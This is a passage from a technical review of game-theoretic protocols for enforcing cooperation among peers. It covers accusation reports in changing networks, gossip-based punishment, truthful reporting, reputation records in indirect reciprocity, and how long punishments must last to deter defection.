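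Where the condition holds, it is sufficient if the exchanges are valuable enough. Vilaça and Rodrigues give a protocol in which agents pass on reports covering the last ρ rounds, and an accused agent must send a burdensome penance message for each accusation before its partner will deal with it. What the agent gets in return must be worth more to it than the burden of the most penance it could owe. A small secret such as a cryptographic key may be worth that much, but a large file often isn't.

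### When refusing to deal backfires

Many exchanges bring only a small net benefit. For these, the standard punishment in folk theorems would be mutual refusal, where both partners send nothing and score 0. Vilaça and Rodrigues describe two ways this punishment fails when links keep changing.

A defector may not know whether its partner has heard about the defection. Suppose there are five agents, and A defects against B in round 1. In round 2, B meets either C or D, and A cannot tell which. In round 3, A meets both C and D. If D has heard about the defection, D will send A nothing, and under the protocol A should send nothing either, since its message would be wasted. If D has not heard, A's silence will look like a new defection, and D or the fifth agent, E, will have to punish A for it later.

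Suppose also that, if D has not heard, A will from then on be the only link between B and C on one side and D and E on the other. A would then do better to keep cooperating with D and E, who would never find out about B. The instruction to refuse D is therefore right in only one of the two networks, and A must act without knowing which one it is in. Vilaça and Rodrigues call this an ambiguous defection, and they prove that no protocol containing one enforces accountability.

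Refusing to deal with an agent also stops news from passing through it. Suppose A has defected against B and C, and C will punish A by refusing to deal with it at their next meeting. Just before that meeting, B meets C. If B defects against C, B's later partners can learn of it only if C tells A. But B knows that C is about to refuse to deal with A, so B can defect without consequences.

The protocol could make an exception and require C to deal with A whenever C has something to report about B. C could then pretend that B had behaved well, refuse A anyway and avoid sending a message. C's later partners would mistake the refusal for the punishment A was due. Vilaça and Rodrigues call C's refusal an unsafe defection. They prove that it rules out accountability in any protocol whose punishments end within a fixed time, provided that agents assume the fewest and simplest deviations that explain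 what they see.

Neither result shows that refusal can never work. But if a protocol relied on it, agents would have to tell when silence is expected and when it isn't, and Vilaça and Rodrigues doubt that agents with limited memory could do this. They turn instead to what they call safe protocols, in which agents always send something. To punish a partner, an agent sends garbage of the same size as the value, along with the usual reports, so the reports keep spreading.

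### One defection, two punishments

Safe protocols also have a coordination problem. Suppose A defects against B in round 1, and B tells C in round 2. Round 3 is the last chance to punish A in time. A may meet B, C or both in that round, but B and C each see only their own link to A, so neither knows whether the other is meeting it. The value may be worth barely more than the message A saved, so missing one value deters A only if it is certain to happen. B and C must therefore each punish A if they meet it, in case the other does not. If A meets both, it is punished twice for one defection.

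This can be a problem even though A did defect. If such rounds keep occurring and A keeps defecting, its punishments come due faster than its partners can carry them out. Eventually A has more punishments due in the next ρ rounds than it has meetings. A then loses nothing by defecting again, because its partners were already going to punish it at every meeting.

To rule this out, Vilaça and Rodrigues introduce a condition called eventual distinguishability, which requires that, from some round onwards, the agents who might punish a defector know enough about the network to avoid this kind of duplication. Vilaça and Rodrigues prove that every safe protocol needs this condition if its punishments are to end within a fixed time. If punishments may go on for longer, a slightly weaker condition is necessary. Rounds in which the agents know too little may then keep occurring, but there must be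 stretches of any given length without them.

### Why connected networks are enough

A protocol for ordinary exchanges exists if the network meets two requirements in every round. Removing any one agent's links must leave the other agents connected to each other, and agents must know each neighbour's degree, which is the number of partners it has in that round.

Because the network is connected, news of a defection can get past the defector. At least one more agent hears it each round, so all n agents know within n rounds. Punishers who know how many partners the defector has can divide the punishments without consulting each other. If A is due x punishments and has d partners, each partner punishes A with probability x/d, or with certainty if x is larger than d.

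Suppose there are 10 agents, and A has three partners in round 5 and defects against one of them. Under the protocol, A is due three punishments, one for each partner it had, whether it defected against one of them or all three. By round 15 everyone has the reports from round 5. If A has four partners in round 15, each punishes it with probability ¾, so A can expect three punishments. If it has only two, both punish it, and the third punishment is postponed until round 25.

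Carrying out all the punishments can take up to n² rounds, so the proof requires a discount factor δ high enough that δ^(n²) · β is at least 1. If a value is worth twice what the sender gives up to send it, δ must be at least about 0.993 for 10 agents and 0.99993 for 100. The messages are also long, because each one carries a report for every pair of agents in each of the last n rounds, which is on the order of 1,000 reports for 10 agents and a million for 100.

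Delays and messages are shorter in networks where an agent's next partners tend to be close to its current ones, as in many social networks. News then only has to travel from one set of neighbours to the next, which might take ρ rounds instead of n. The longest delay falls from the order of n² to ρn, and message length from n³ to ρn².

If agents do not know each other's degrees, they can ask, but they may get false answers. An agent with one partner and one punishment due could claim to have n − 1 partners, which would cut its chance of punishment from certainty to 1/(n − 1). Vilaça and Rodrigues address this by splitting the exchange into three steps: partners swap encrypted values, then state their degrees, and finally send the keys, or a useless key if they are punishing. Reports include the claimed degrees, so a lie is discovered later and punished. After lying about its degree, an agent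 can withhold only a key. If sending keys takes few enough resources, the agent gains less from the lie and the defection together than it will lose from the punishment.

### Gossip over fixed links

Reports are easier to manage when the links between agents never change. In an earlier paper, *On the Effectiveness of Punishments in a Repeated Epidemic Dissemination Game*, Vilaça and Rodrigues (2013) studied a gossip network. A source sends out a stream of messages, and each node forwards them to its neighbours with some probability. Each node also counts the messages it receives from each neighbour over a fixed period, and sends out an accusation if a neighbour has forwarded too few.

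In the simplest version, every node learns of every defection immediately. When node i defects against node j, the nodes in a reaction set should respond for a fixed number of stages, τ. This set always includes i and j, and may include i's other suppliers, which stop sending i anything. Each pair of neighbours also has a defection set, which lists the recent defections both should respond to and the age of each. Both use it to calculate how much each should forward to the other, so neither mistakes a punishment for a new defection.

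When accusations take time to spread, any node that hears one may respond, and the model no longer needs reaction sets. But a node that hears an accusation two stages before its neighbour waits two stages before acting on it. Waiting avoids ambiguous defections only because the model assumes that every node knows how long each accusation takes to reach every other node. Agents whose links change unpredictably would not know these delays.

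The 2013 model also shows why reports are worth sending. In a gossip network most messages arrive by several routes, so a defector loses little if only its victim stops supplying it. Where nodes have more neighbours than they need and miss only 1 message in 100, punishment by the victim alone works only if the benefit of receiving a message is more than 100 times the burden of forwarding it. If all of the defector's suppliers punish it, the required ratio of benefit to burden need not rise as delivery becomes more reliable, and under favourable conditions it is at most about twice the theoretical minimum.

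Cutting off a defector's supply works only if the accusation can reach its suppliers without passing through the defector. In a tree, a node can cheat only those downstream of it, and none of them can cut off its supply. Some networks with loops, such as directed cycles, also fail in this way.

The suppliers must also punish at the same time. Suppose a defector has four suppliers, who hear of the defection one stage apart and each cut the defector off for one stage. The defector then always has three suppliers left and may miss almost nothing. Vilaça and Rodrigues solve this by having every supplier keep punishing until the last one has heard, and then for τ more stages. They recommend a τ at least about as long as the slowest accusation takes to arrive.

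Longer punishments do not fully make up for delays in reporting. Under permanent punishment, the smallest discount factor that sustains cooperation is roughly the ratio of forwarding cost to benefit, raised to the power 1/d, where d is the longest delay in stages. If the forwarding cost is a tenth of the benefit, this minimum is about 0.79 for a delay of 10 stages and 0.95 for a delay of 50.

### Getting a name past a liar

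The 2013 model assumes that nodes pass accusations on faithfully. In Benso's 2025 folk theorem, players have fixed neighbours, send messages for free and may lie in them, although at most one player breaks the communication rules at a time. The theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected when any one player is removed. A ring is 2-connected, but a star is not, because all news has to go through the player at the centre. Vilaça and Rodrigues impose essentially the same requirement in every round of their changing network, again so that there is a way around any single agent.

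When a player deviates, its neighbours start a protocol that works as follows.

1. In every period, each player who knows about the deviation sends its neighbours the deviator's name and the date, with a new random number that serves as an authentication key.
2. If a player catches a neighbour lying, it sends out a warning that quotes the key from the false message. Only the liar's neighbours received that key, so anyone else who invented a warning would almost certainly get the number wrong.
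3. Time is divided into blocks of 2n′ − 3 periods, where n′ is the number of players in the network's longest cycle. A player accepts a name if one neighbour has repeated it n′ − 1 times within a block and no valid warning has arrived from its other neighbours.

Benso proves that nobody ever accepts a false name and that at least one more player learns the true one in each block. Everyone therefore knows it after at most

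L = 1 + (n′ − 3)(2n′ − 3)

periods. This is 15 periods if the longest cycle has 5 players and 120 if it has 10. News alone would cross a ring of 10 in a few periods, so most of the wait is the price of screening out lies. Collective punishment begins only once the L periods are over. The theorem allows for this by assuming that players are patient enough, so it offers little comfort to agents with a discount factor of 0.9.

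Several liars at once could defeat the protocol. Benso conjectures that handling k simultaneous deviators would require a network in which every pair of players is on k separate cycles, and leaves coalitions for later work. Vilaça and Rodrigues also leave collusion as an open question, since two agents working together could suppress accusations against each other.

### Why agents would report truthfully

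Agents who have a route for their reports may still have no reason to send them. Vilaça and Rodrigues address this in their 2016 protocols by ensuring that agents gain nothing by lying. Agents decide how to treat another agent only from reports about it, and they ignore what it says about itself. Messages have a fixed length, as with BAR-B's padding, so an agent saves nothing by leaving reports out.

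If a fixed length doesn't leave room for every report, a defector could make up so many reports that other agents have to discard the accusations against it. Vilaça and Rodrigues suggest that each agent sign the reports it issues, which would stop a defector from inventing reports in other agents' names. Even then, an agent is no better or worse off for telling the truth about others, so a small outside motive, such as a grudge or a bribe, could make it lie.

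It matters a great deal that agents have no say in their own records. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies players who meet anonymous partners at random and decide which signals about their own past to disclose. Very long-lived players almost never cooperate in this setting, although folk theorems usually find that a longer future helps. Players with intermediate lifespans can sustain some cooperation, but only if their actions are substitutes, meaning that cooperating costs a player more against a cooperator than against a defector. (The backup example has this property, since the cost is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.)

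*Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that even victims may prefer not to report a defection. In its example, Ann, Bob and Carol each have a partnership with the other two, and each pair meets at random times. At every meeting, both partners choose an effort a, which lowers their own payoff by a² and raises the other's by a + a². If both work, each gains a. If one shirks, the shirker gains the full a + a². More effort is better for everyone but makes shirking more tempting.

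Suppose that each pair meets once a year on average and that the players discount the future at 10 per cent a year. How much effort they can sustain depends on what Ann would lose by shirking on Bob:

- If only Bob punishes her, Ann gains a² today and loses future cooperation worth 10a, so the highest effort they can sustain is 10.
- If Carol automatically finds out and both shun Ann for ever, she loses two partnerships, and the limit rises to 20.
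- If Carol finds out only when Bob tells her, Ann may meet Carol first and cheat her as well. This lowers the limit to about 13.2.

The last figure assumes that Bob will tell Carol. Suppose Ann cheats Bob, and he then meets Carol, who hasn't heard about it. If he tells her, both of them will shun Ann permanently. Bob then has only one partnership left to lose, so Carol can trust him only up to an effort of 10. Telling the truth is worth 110 to him, 10 today and 100 in the future. If he says nothing, Carol will put in an effort of 13.2, and Bob can shirk and collect 13.2 + 13.2², or about 188. He therefore gains more by hiding what Ann did and cheating Carol.

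Bob tells the truth only if the usual effort is 10 or less, which each pair could have sustained without any reports. Ali and Miller prove more generally that under permanent ostracism, no player can expect more than they would get if each pair relied on its own threats. Players in their model cannot forge evidence but can hide it, as Bob hides his proof of what Ann did, so signatures and proofs of misbehaviour would not help.

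Forgiveness gives Bob a reason to report Ann. If she will eventually return, he can look forward to working with her again, and cheating Carol would delay this because he would then have to wait for forgiveness himself. Ann has less to fear from temporary ostracism, but Bob is willing to trigger it. Ali and Miller prove that if players are patient enough, or the society is large enough, some form of temporary ostracism does strictly better than permanent ostracism.

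The negative result depends partly on how the model treats time. *Ostracism and Forgiveness Online Appendix* (Ali and Miller, 2016) includes an example with discrete rounds in which permanent ostracism outperforms punishment by the victim alone, so protocols that run in rounds may have some room to avoid this result. Bob's dilemma also depends on Ann no longer being able to punish him. In the safe protocols of Vilaça and Rodrigues, an agent under punishment keeps exchanging messages and punishing others, so it can still punish the victim who reported it.

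Another remedy is to arrange the exchange so that only one side can gain by cheating. Ali and Miller (2020), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, study buyers and sellers who trade repeatedly and gossip about each other. If both sides act at the same time, permanent ostracism again supports no more trade than each pair could manage alone, even when traders have verifiable evidence. If the buyer pays first, only the seller is tempted to cheat. A buyer who reports a dishonest seller does not become less trustworthy, because sellers never had to trust the buyer. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium even without evidence for the accusations, and it allows as much trade as if honest traders were forced to tell the truth.

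In a backup swap, both sides are tempted to cheat. If owners instead paid for storage in advance, only the storers could gain by cheating, and owners would have less reason to keep quiet when a storer lost their files.

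## How much agents must remember

Game theorists usually assume perfect recall, meaning that agents remember everything they have observed, and Vilaça and Rodrigues do the same in their model of changing networks. With perfect recall, a protocol can prescribe a different action for every possible history, but the number of histories grows quickly. Each round of a prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so 20 rounds have about a trillion possible histories. In practice, therefore, an agent has to act on a summary that fits in its memory.

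### Protocols that let agents forget

Vilaça and Rodrigues treat a protocol as a state machine. The current state determines what each agent does, and what happens in the round determines the next state. They call a protocol bounded if it has finitely many states and agents that follow it return to full cooperation within a fixed time, whatever state they start from.

A protocol with few states may never return to cooperation after a defection. Permanent retaliation needs only two states, cooperation and punishment, but agents never leave the second. Tit for tat requires an agent to remember only its partner's last move, yet two such agents never return to mutual cooperation after a single defection. A protocol that punishes for five rounds and then resumes cooperation needs six states.

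A time limit on punishment also lets agents delete old reports. In Vilaça and Rodrigues's protocol for valuable exchanges, each agent stores one report per agent for each of the last ρ rounds, showing whether that agent defected against anyone in that round. The network guarantees that somebody has a chance to punish a defection within ρ rounds, so older reports are no longer needed. With 100 agents and ρ = 20, each agent stores 2,000 yes-or-no entries, or 250 bytes. If news took twice as long to reach a punisher, agents would need twice the storage.

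Undelivered messages also take up memory. A BAR-B machine holds back its messages to any peer that owes it one, so a silent peer could force it to store more and more. Aiyer and colleagues set the one-week limit to prevent this. After a week, the machine keeps only the peer's entry on its list of suspects, which takes up one bit when the machine publishes the list. The machine never deals with that peer again, so Aiyer and colleagues chose a limit much longer than any disconnection they expected between honest machines. BAR-B therefore saves memory by excluding the peer permanently, which a bounded protocol would not allow.

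### Cooperation among strangers

In a large population, an agent may never meet the same partner twice. Its memory of past partners is then of little use, and it needs to know how each new partner has treated others. Biologists call cooperation based on this knowledge indirect reciprocity.

How much agents need to know depends on the payoffs, which economists usually put on a common scale. Each agent gets 0 if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l. So g is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l is the gain from defecting against a defector. In the backup example, deleting a partner's files gains an agent 2 points if the partner keeps its side of the bargain and 1 point if it doesn't. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 points more than mutual defection, so dividing by 2 gives g = 1 and l = 0.5.

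Agents can punish strangers without any record, through a contagion that Kandori described in 1992. Heller and Mohlin (2017) explain in *Observations on Cooperation* that every agent starts by cooperating, but the victim of a defection defects against its next partner, who then does the same to another. An agent needs to remember only whether it has ever come across a defection. Agents are deterred from defecting because cooperation would eventually collapse around them.

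The collapse can take a long time to reach the culprit. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so in a population of a million, at least 19 rounds pass before half are defecting. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, note that cooperation is impossible with so little information if the population is large relative to the agents' patience. Heller and Mohlin show that contagion also fails if even a small fraction of agents are "committed", meaning they follow a fixed rule whether or not it benefits them. Dilmé (2016), in *Helping Behavior in Large Societies*, found equilibria in which agents keep helping each other even though some never help, but Heller and Mohlin class this as a knife-edge case in which g exactly equals l.

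### Counting past defections

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, study one of the simplest possible records, a count of how often an agent has defected. When two agents meet, they see each other's counts and nothing else. An agent has a good record until its count reaches a limit, K, and a bad record for the rest of its life after that. Two agents with good records cooperate, and if either has a bad record, both defect. Now and then the system mistakenly records a cooperation as a defection. Agents leave at random, and newcomers with a count of zero replace them. (An agent that could return under a new name would therefore never have to live with a bad record.)

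If K is too low, mistakes ruin too many records. If it is too high, an agent with a clean record can defect several times without consequences. Even with the best choice of K, there is a limit to how much cooperation is possible, because of agents that are one defection away from a bad record. Suppose that a share μ of the population has good records, and such an agent meets a partner with a bad one. The protocol tells it to defect, which will ruin its own record. It could instead cooperate, lose l, and keep its good record until it next met a bad partner. On average it would meet μ/(1 − μ) good partners first, and gain 1 from each. It therefore follows the protocol only if

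l ≥ μ/(1 − μ), or μ ≤ l/(1 + l).

Clark and colleagues prove that when lives are long and mistakes are rare, this protocol can sustain cooperation only if g is less than l/(1 + l), and that the share of cooperators can then reach l/(1 + l). This share is about 71 per cent when g = 0.5 and l = 2.5. No other protocol in which bad records are permanent does better. In the backup example, l/(1 + l) is one third and g is 1, so counting defections supports no cooperation.

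### How punishers acquire bad records

If agents remember only how many times each agent has defected, they cannot tell a cheat from an agent that punished one. Suppose A deletes B's files, and C, who knows about it, later deletes A's files as the protocol requires. When D meets C, it sees one defection on C's record, just as it would on A's. If D punishes C, D will also have a defection on its record, and D's next partner will not be able to tell why.

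One of Clark and colleagues' examples shows how far this can go. Agents have an 80 per cent chance of surviving each round, the system misrecords 2 per cent of cooperations, and a single recorded defection makes a record bad. Mistakes alone would leave about 7 per cent of the population with bad records. But an agent that meets one of these must defect, and so acquires a bad record too. To keep a good record, an agent has to survive, meet a partner with a good record and escape a recording error. Counting newcomers, the share with good records therefore settles where

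μ = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.98 × μ²,

which gives μ ≈ 0.25. Punishing the 7 per cent has left 75 per cent with bad records. If K is 2 instead of 1, the same population can settle at about 65 or about 99 per cent good records, depending on where it starts.

Better calibration cannot always solve the problem. If a record shows only an agent's own actions, a defection damages its future by the same amount whoever the partner was. An agent will therefore cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones only if it gains more by defecting against the bad ones, which requires l to be greater than g. Clark and colleagues proved in 2021 that if g is at least as large as l, permanent defection is the only equilibrium in which each agent's choice is strictly its best. In the backup example, g is at least as large as l, so even a complete record of an owner's past actions would not help.

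Other situations are more favourable. Driving off a predator is much less dangerous when others join in, so an animal gains more by holding back when its partner also holds back, which makes l greater than g. In the standard economic models, l can also be greater than g for firms that compete by choosing prices, while g is usually greater than l for firms that choose quantities.

When l is greater than g, a more detailed record makes more cooperation possible. Clark and colleagues show that if the record lists actions in order, nearly everyone can cooperate as long as g is less than 1 or l is greater than g + g². With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the share of cooperators rises from 71 per cent to almost 100. Agents achieve this by dividing the rounds into separate threads. With ten threads, what an agent did in round 3 affects how others treat it in rounds 13, 23 and so on, but not in between, so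 one recording error affects only a tenth of its later rounds. This works only if the record shows when each defection happened.

If g is 1 or more, an agent that is one defection away from permanent exclusion must also cooperate with everybody, including defectors. Defectors profit from this leniency, but it keeps more agents from being excluded, so the others meet fewer partners they have to punish. The value that l must exceed also jumps from 1 to 2 as g passes 1.

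Two changes to the exchange can make a record of actions sufficient for any values of g and l. The first is to let agents walk away from a partner instead of cheating it. Nobody gains by walking away from a cooperator, so the record does not have to count it as an offence. The second is to make cheating possible for only one side. If owners pay for storage in advance, only the storers can cheat. A count of each storer's offences is then enough, because owners have no record that turning down a bad storer could damage.

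### Sampling a partner's past

Agents often know little about a stranger. In Heller and Mohlin's model, each agent sees a small random sample of its partner's past actions. A few agents are committed to fixed strategies, and the rest do whatever benefits them most in the long run.

If l is greater than g, two sampled actions are enough to sustain cooperation. Agents cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, some defect and others don't. This split is needed because an agent could defect occasionally without being punished if everyone overlooked a single defection, while punishers would lose more from reduced cooperation than they gained by retaliating if everyone retaliated. If agents sample only one action, cooperation also requires g to be at most 1.

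If g is greater than l, permanent defection is the only equilibrium that survives the presence of committed agents, no matter how many actions agents see. Agents then gain most by defecting against partners who are likely to cooperate. An agent that sees many defections expects its partner to defect again, so it has less reason to defect itself. Habitual defectors would therefore be treated better than cooperators. This result assumes that agents respond only to the sample. Without that assumption, Heller and Mohlin prove only that full cooperation is impossible. They get the same conditions if agents see the partner's most recent actions instead of a random sample.

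Heller and Mohlin also varied what agents learn about each sampled encounter. The conditions below are for samples of at least two.

| What an agent sees of each encounter | When cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| What the partner did | g < l |
| Only whether both sides cooperated | g < (l + 1)/2 |
| What both sides did | g < (l + 1)/2 |
| What the partner did, but only if the other side cooperated | Any prisoner's dilemma |

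The fraction (l + 1)/2 comes from how defections multiply. An unprovoked defection gains the defector g, and each later retaliation lowers the defector's payoff by l + 1, from 1 to −l. Deterrence therefore takes an average of g/(l + 1) retaliations. If agents see only whether both sides cooperated, a defection marks the victim's record as well as the defector's, and each mark has to cause that many retaliations. When g is greater than (l + 1)/2, each mark causes more than half a retaliation on average, so each defection leads to more than one new defection and cooperation collapses.

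More information can therefore undermine cooperation. With g = 2.5 and l = 3, cooperation can last if agents see only what the partner did, but not if they see what both sides did. The arrangement in the last row works for all payoffs because its records omit what agents did to defectors, so agents can punish without damaging their own reputations.

### Labels that take the victim into account

The theory of indirect reciprocity began with a record much like a count, the "image score" of Nowak and Sigmund. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes this score, which goes up by one each time an agent helps someone and down by one each time it refuses. Agents help only those with a score above zero. Clark and colleagues point out that an agent has no positive reason to follow this rule. Its partner's score has no effect on its own future, so it will help some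 partners and refuse others only if it is indifferent between helping and refusing.

Standing is a label that solves the problem of the punisher. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it by defecting against an agent in good standing. A was in bad standing when C deleted A's files, so C stays in good standing and D has no reason to punish C. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) proposed a stricter version in which helping a bad agent also earns a bad label and refusing to help one earns a good label.

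Judging agents by their standing requires extra information. To judge C, D must know A's standing at the time. That depended on B's standing when A cheated B, which depended on how B had treated others. Clark and colleagues doubt that many groups could track all this without a central record.

Clark and colleagues' 2021 paper uses a simpler record, which includes what an agent's partners did to it but not what standing those partners had. Two agents that meet can see each other's records, so both know when a punishment is due, and both defect. Mutual defection on a record is therefore a sign of justified punishment, while one-sided defection suggests that something went wrong. With such records, nearly all agents can cooperate in any prisoner's dilemma if they live long and errors are rare.

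In one version, an agent in good standing loses it after any outcome other than mutual cooperation or mutual defection, even if it was the victim. It returns to good standing after M rounds of mutual defection. In the backup example, M = 2 is enough for agents that expect to stay a long time, because an agent gains 2 points by deleting a partner's files and loses about 2 points in each round of punishment. An agent's standing then has only three possible values: good, two rounds left to serve, and one round left. This small record supports cooperation in a game where a complete list of an agent's own actions cannot. If a recording error hits an agent in good standing once in 100 rounds, about 2 per cent of the population is serving a punishment at any time.

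Clark and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Heller and Mohlin's finding that seeing both sides' actions is not always enough. But Heller and Mohlin's agents draw samples privately, so an agent about to be punished often doesn't know it and cooperates, which leaves a one-sided defection on the punisher's record. In Clark and colleagues' model, the target knows it will be punished and defects too.

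The shortcut also requires both partners to choose their actions before seeing what the other does. If an agent can act before its partner can respond, records of the two sides' actions support no more cooperation than a single round would. Clark and colleagues' protocols work for any order of moves if the record can also take the partner's record into account, but agents then have to store the information the shortcut was meant to avoid storing.

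### When agents disagree about who is good

A label helps agents coordinate only if they agree on it. Agents that keep their own labels will sometimes make mistakes or miss an encounter, so their labels will differ slightly, and some rules turn these small differences into large ones.

Stern judging is especially vulnerable to disagreement between observers. Suppose two observers watch C deal with A, and one thinks A is good while the other thinks A is bad. If C helps A, the first labels C good and the second labels C bad. If C refuses, they give the opposite labels, so they disagree about C whatever C does. Observers who agree about A will still disagree about C if exactly one of them makes a mistake.

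If each observer misjudges 1 action in 100 independently, exactly one of the two is mistaken about 2 per cent of the time. Let d be the chance that they disagree about an agent. After everyone has acted and received a new label, it becomes roughly

d + 0.02 × (1 − 2d).

If agents start in complete agreement, disagreement reaches about 17 per cent after 10 such updates and 43 per cent after 50. Rarer mistakes slow this rise, but disagreement still approaches 50 per cent. At that point, knowing one agent's label for C does not help predict another's. A defector is then as likely as a cooperator to have a good label, without giving up anything to help others.

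The milder standing rule slows this because it never penalises help. Two observers who disagree about A will still agree that C is good if C helps A, so their disagreement spreads to C only if C refuses to help. Mild rules may still not be enough. Christian Hilbe and colleagues modelled populations in which information is incomplete and agents make mistakes. According to IST Austria, where most of them worked, strategies that had succeeded in earlier models did not lead to lasting cooperation, and in most cases did not evolve at all.

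Graded reputations are one possible repair. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces the two labels with scores, so that a single misjudgement need not change how an agent is treated. If observers again misjudge 1 action in 100 and go by an agent's latest action alone, they will wrongly regard a reliable cooperator as bad 1 per cent of the time. Requiring at least two bad judgements out of the last five reduces this to about 0.1 per cent, but it also lets a real defector get away with one defection in every five actions.

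Partners can also tell each other their assessments before they act. Clark and colleagues expect that differing opinions would then have little effect on their counting protocol. Each partner would know whether the other was about to cooperate or defect, although a justified punishment would still add to the punisher's count. They leave open what happens when agents keep their assessments private.

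## Punishing by refusal or by harm, and who bears the cost

An agent that learns of a defection can withhold cooperation for a time, or shun the defector by refusing all further dealings with it. It can also actively harm the defector, for example by sending garbage of the same size as the data it promised, or by paying to have the defector fined. The choice affects how much the punisher loses and whether the two agents can still exchange reports about others.

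### What each punishment costs the punisher

Two agents in Vilaça and Rodrigues's changing networks might each lose 1 by sending a value, lose 0.5 by receiving one, and gain 2 from the partner's value. A normal exchange then earns each of them 0.5. An agent that defects by sending nothing saves 1.

If both agents refuse to deal at their next meeting, each scores 0 instead of 0.5. The defector loses less than it saved by defecting, and the punisher loses as much as the defector. Sending garbage is a much stronger punishment. Garbage takes as much bandwidth to send as the real value, so a punisher that sends it and receives the defector's value in return still earns 0.5. The defector bears the usual burden of sending and receiving but gets nothing useful, so it scores −1.5, which is 2 less than usual.

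| Punishment | Punisher loses | Defector loses | Can reports pass between them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse to deal once | 0.5 | 0.5 | Not at that meeting |
| Both refuse for ever (shunning) | 0.5 at every later meeting | 0.5 at every later meeting | Never again |
| Punisher sends garbage once | 0 | 2 | Yes |

The defector keeps sending its own value because stopping would count as a new defection. But an agent that can leave the system can always score 0 by leaving, which limits how much harm the others can do to it. If one garbage message is followed by normal exchanges forever, staying is worth −1.5 + 0.5δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 0 only if δ ≥ 0.75, so a less patient defector would leave. Garbage also lowers the pair's combined score by 2, while a refusal lowers it by only 1.

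Agents can also use garbage to balance an exchange. Vilaça and Rodrigues describe a streaming protocol called BAR Gossip, in which an agent with less to offer than its partner sometimes sends garbage to make up the difference. Its successor, FlightPath, saved this bandwidth by tolerating limited imbalances, but its designers accepted an approximate equilibrium, in which agents may gain a little by deviating.

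Shunning can weaken the whole network. In a ring, news can get around any one member by going the other way. Shunning one member turns the ring into a line, where every member except the two at the ends can block accusations against itself. The defector's victim may also become less trustworthy after losing a partner, as Bob did in Ali and Miller's example.

### The shortest punishment that deters

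A punishment of limited length lets cooperation resume, so it is worth knowing how short it can be. In the backup owners' prisoner's dilemma, a defection gains 2, and each later round of mutual defection costs 2. If both owners defect for m rounds and then cooperate again, the threat deters a defection when

2(δ + δ² + … + δᵐ) ≥ 2.

With δ = 0.6, the sum in brackets is 0.6 after one round, 0.96 after two and 1.176 after three, so the punishment must last three rounds. With δ = 0.9, the sum is 0.9 after one round and 1.71 after two, so two rounds are enough. The threat is credible for the same reason that permanent retaliation is.

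If someone falsely accuses one of the owners, the punishment begins in the next round, and both lose 2 in every round it lasts.

| | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest punishment that deters | 3 rounds | 2 rounds |
| Present value each owner loses under that punishment | 2.35 | 3.42 |
| Present value each owner loses under permanent retaliation | 3 | 18 |

Forgiving therefore helps patient agents a great deal but impatient agents only a little, because impatient agents need a longer punishment and care less about the later rounds that forgiveness would restore. The difference between forgiveness and permanent retaliation is even larger over a long relationship. If a false accusation comes after every 100 rounds of cooperation on average, two-round punishments take up about 2 per cent of the time and lower the average score only from 3 to 2.96, whereas permanent retaliation would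 lower it towards 1.

At δ = 0.9, the shortest punishment, two rounds, deters defection only if agents detect at least 58.5 per cent of defections, because the expected loss must still be at least 2. If they detect half, they need three rounds. If they detect only one in ten, even permanent retaliation is not enough.

### When the agents are unequal

The same length of punishment may not suit both partners. *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) analyses partners who differ in patience and in how much they gain by defecting. After the first defection, both partners defect for a limited time and then cooperate again. After a second, they defect until the game ends.

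The punishment has to meet two conditions. The defector must not come out ahead over the rounds from the defection to the end of the punishment. And when the punishment ends, the victim must prefer to resume cooperating rather than defect in turn. The first condition sets a minimum length, which is the smallest whole number m that satisfies

m ≥ log_δ[(a + b(δ − 1) − dδ)/(a − d)] − 1,

where a is the payoff from mutual cooperation, b the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, d the payoff from mutual defection, and δ the defector's discount factor. The backup payoffs of 3, 5 and 1 reduce the fraction to 2δ − 1, and the formula then gives the same answers as above, three rounds and two.

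In one of Parilina and colleagues' examples, the game lasts 20 rounds, and a player gets 10 in a round of mutual cooperation, 15 by defecting and 3 while being punished. One round of punishment is enough to deter a player with a discount factor of 0.9, but a player with a discount factor of 0.45 needs three. If a protocol punished every defector for only one round, the less patient player would gain 5 by defecting and lose only 0.45 × 7 = 3.15. The minimum also depends on how much a player can get by defecting. It rises to five rounds for a player with a discount factor of 0.47 who can get 16, while its partner, who has a discount factor of 0.99 and can get 11, needs only one.

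These lengths assume the protocol's designers know how patient each agent is. If they don't, they have to make the punishment long enough for the least patient agent they want to deter, and everyone then loses more from each false accusation.

The second condition sets a maximum punishment length, which depends on the victim. If too few rounds remain after the punishment, the victim does better by defecting than by cooperating again. In the example with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.45, no punishment length satisfies both conditions if a player defects after round 15, so the players then defect until the end.

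A fixed end also brings back the problem of the last round, in which either player gains 5 by defecting. Parilina and colleagues therefore prove only an approximate equilibrium, in which players don't deviate for gains below some limit. Valued from the first round, the gain is only 5 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.675, but it is still 5 for a player who has reached round 20. The minimum lengths are unaffected, because their formula doesn't include the length of the game and applies equally to an open-ended one.

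The "limited retaliation" strategy is also less forgiving than it sounds. A second defection ends cooperation, so a second false accusation would too. This matters less over 20 rounds than it would in an arrangement meant to last for years.

### The victim alone, or everyone

A longer punishment may not help if the defector has other partners. This is why punishment by the victim alone was so weak in Vilaça and Rodrigues's 2013 study of gossip networks.

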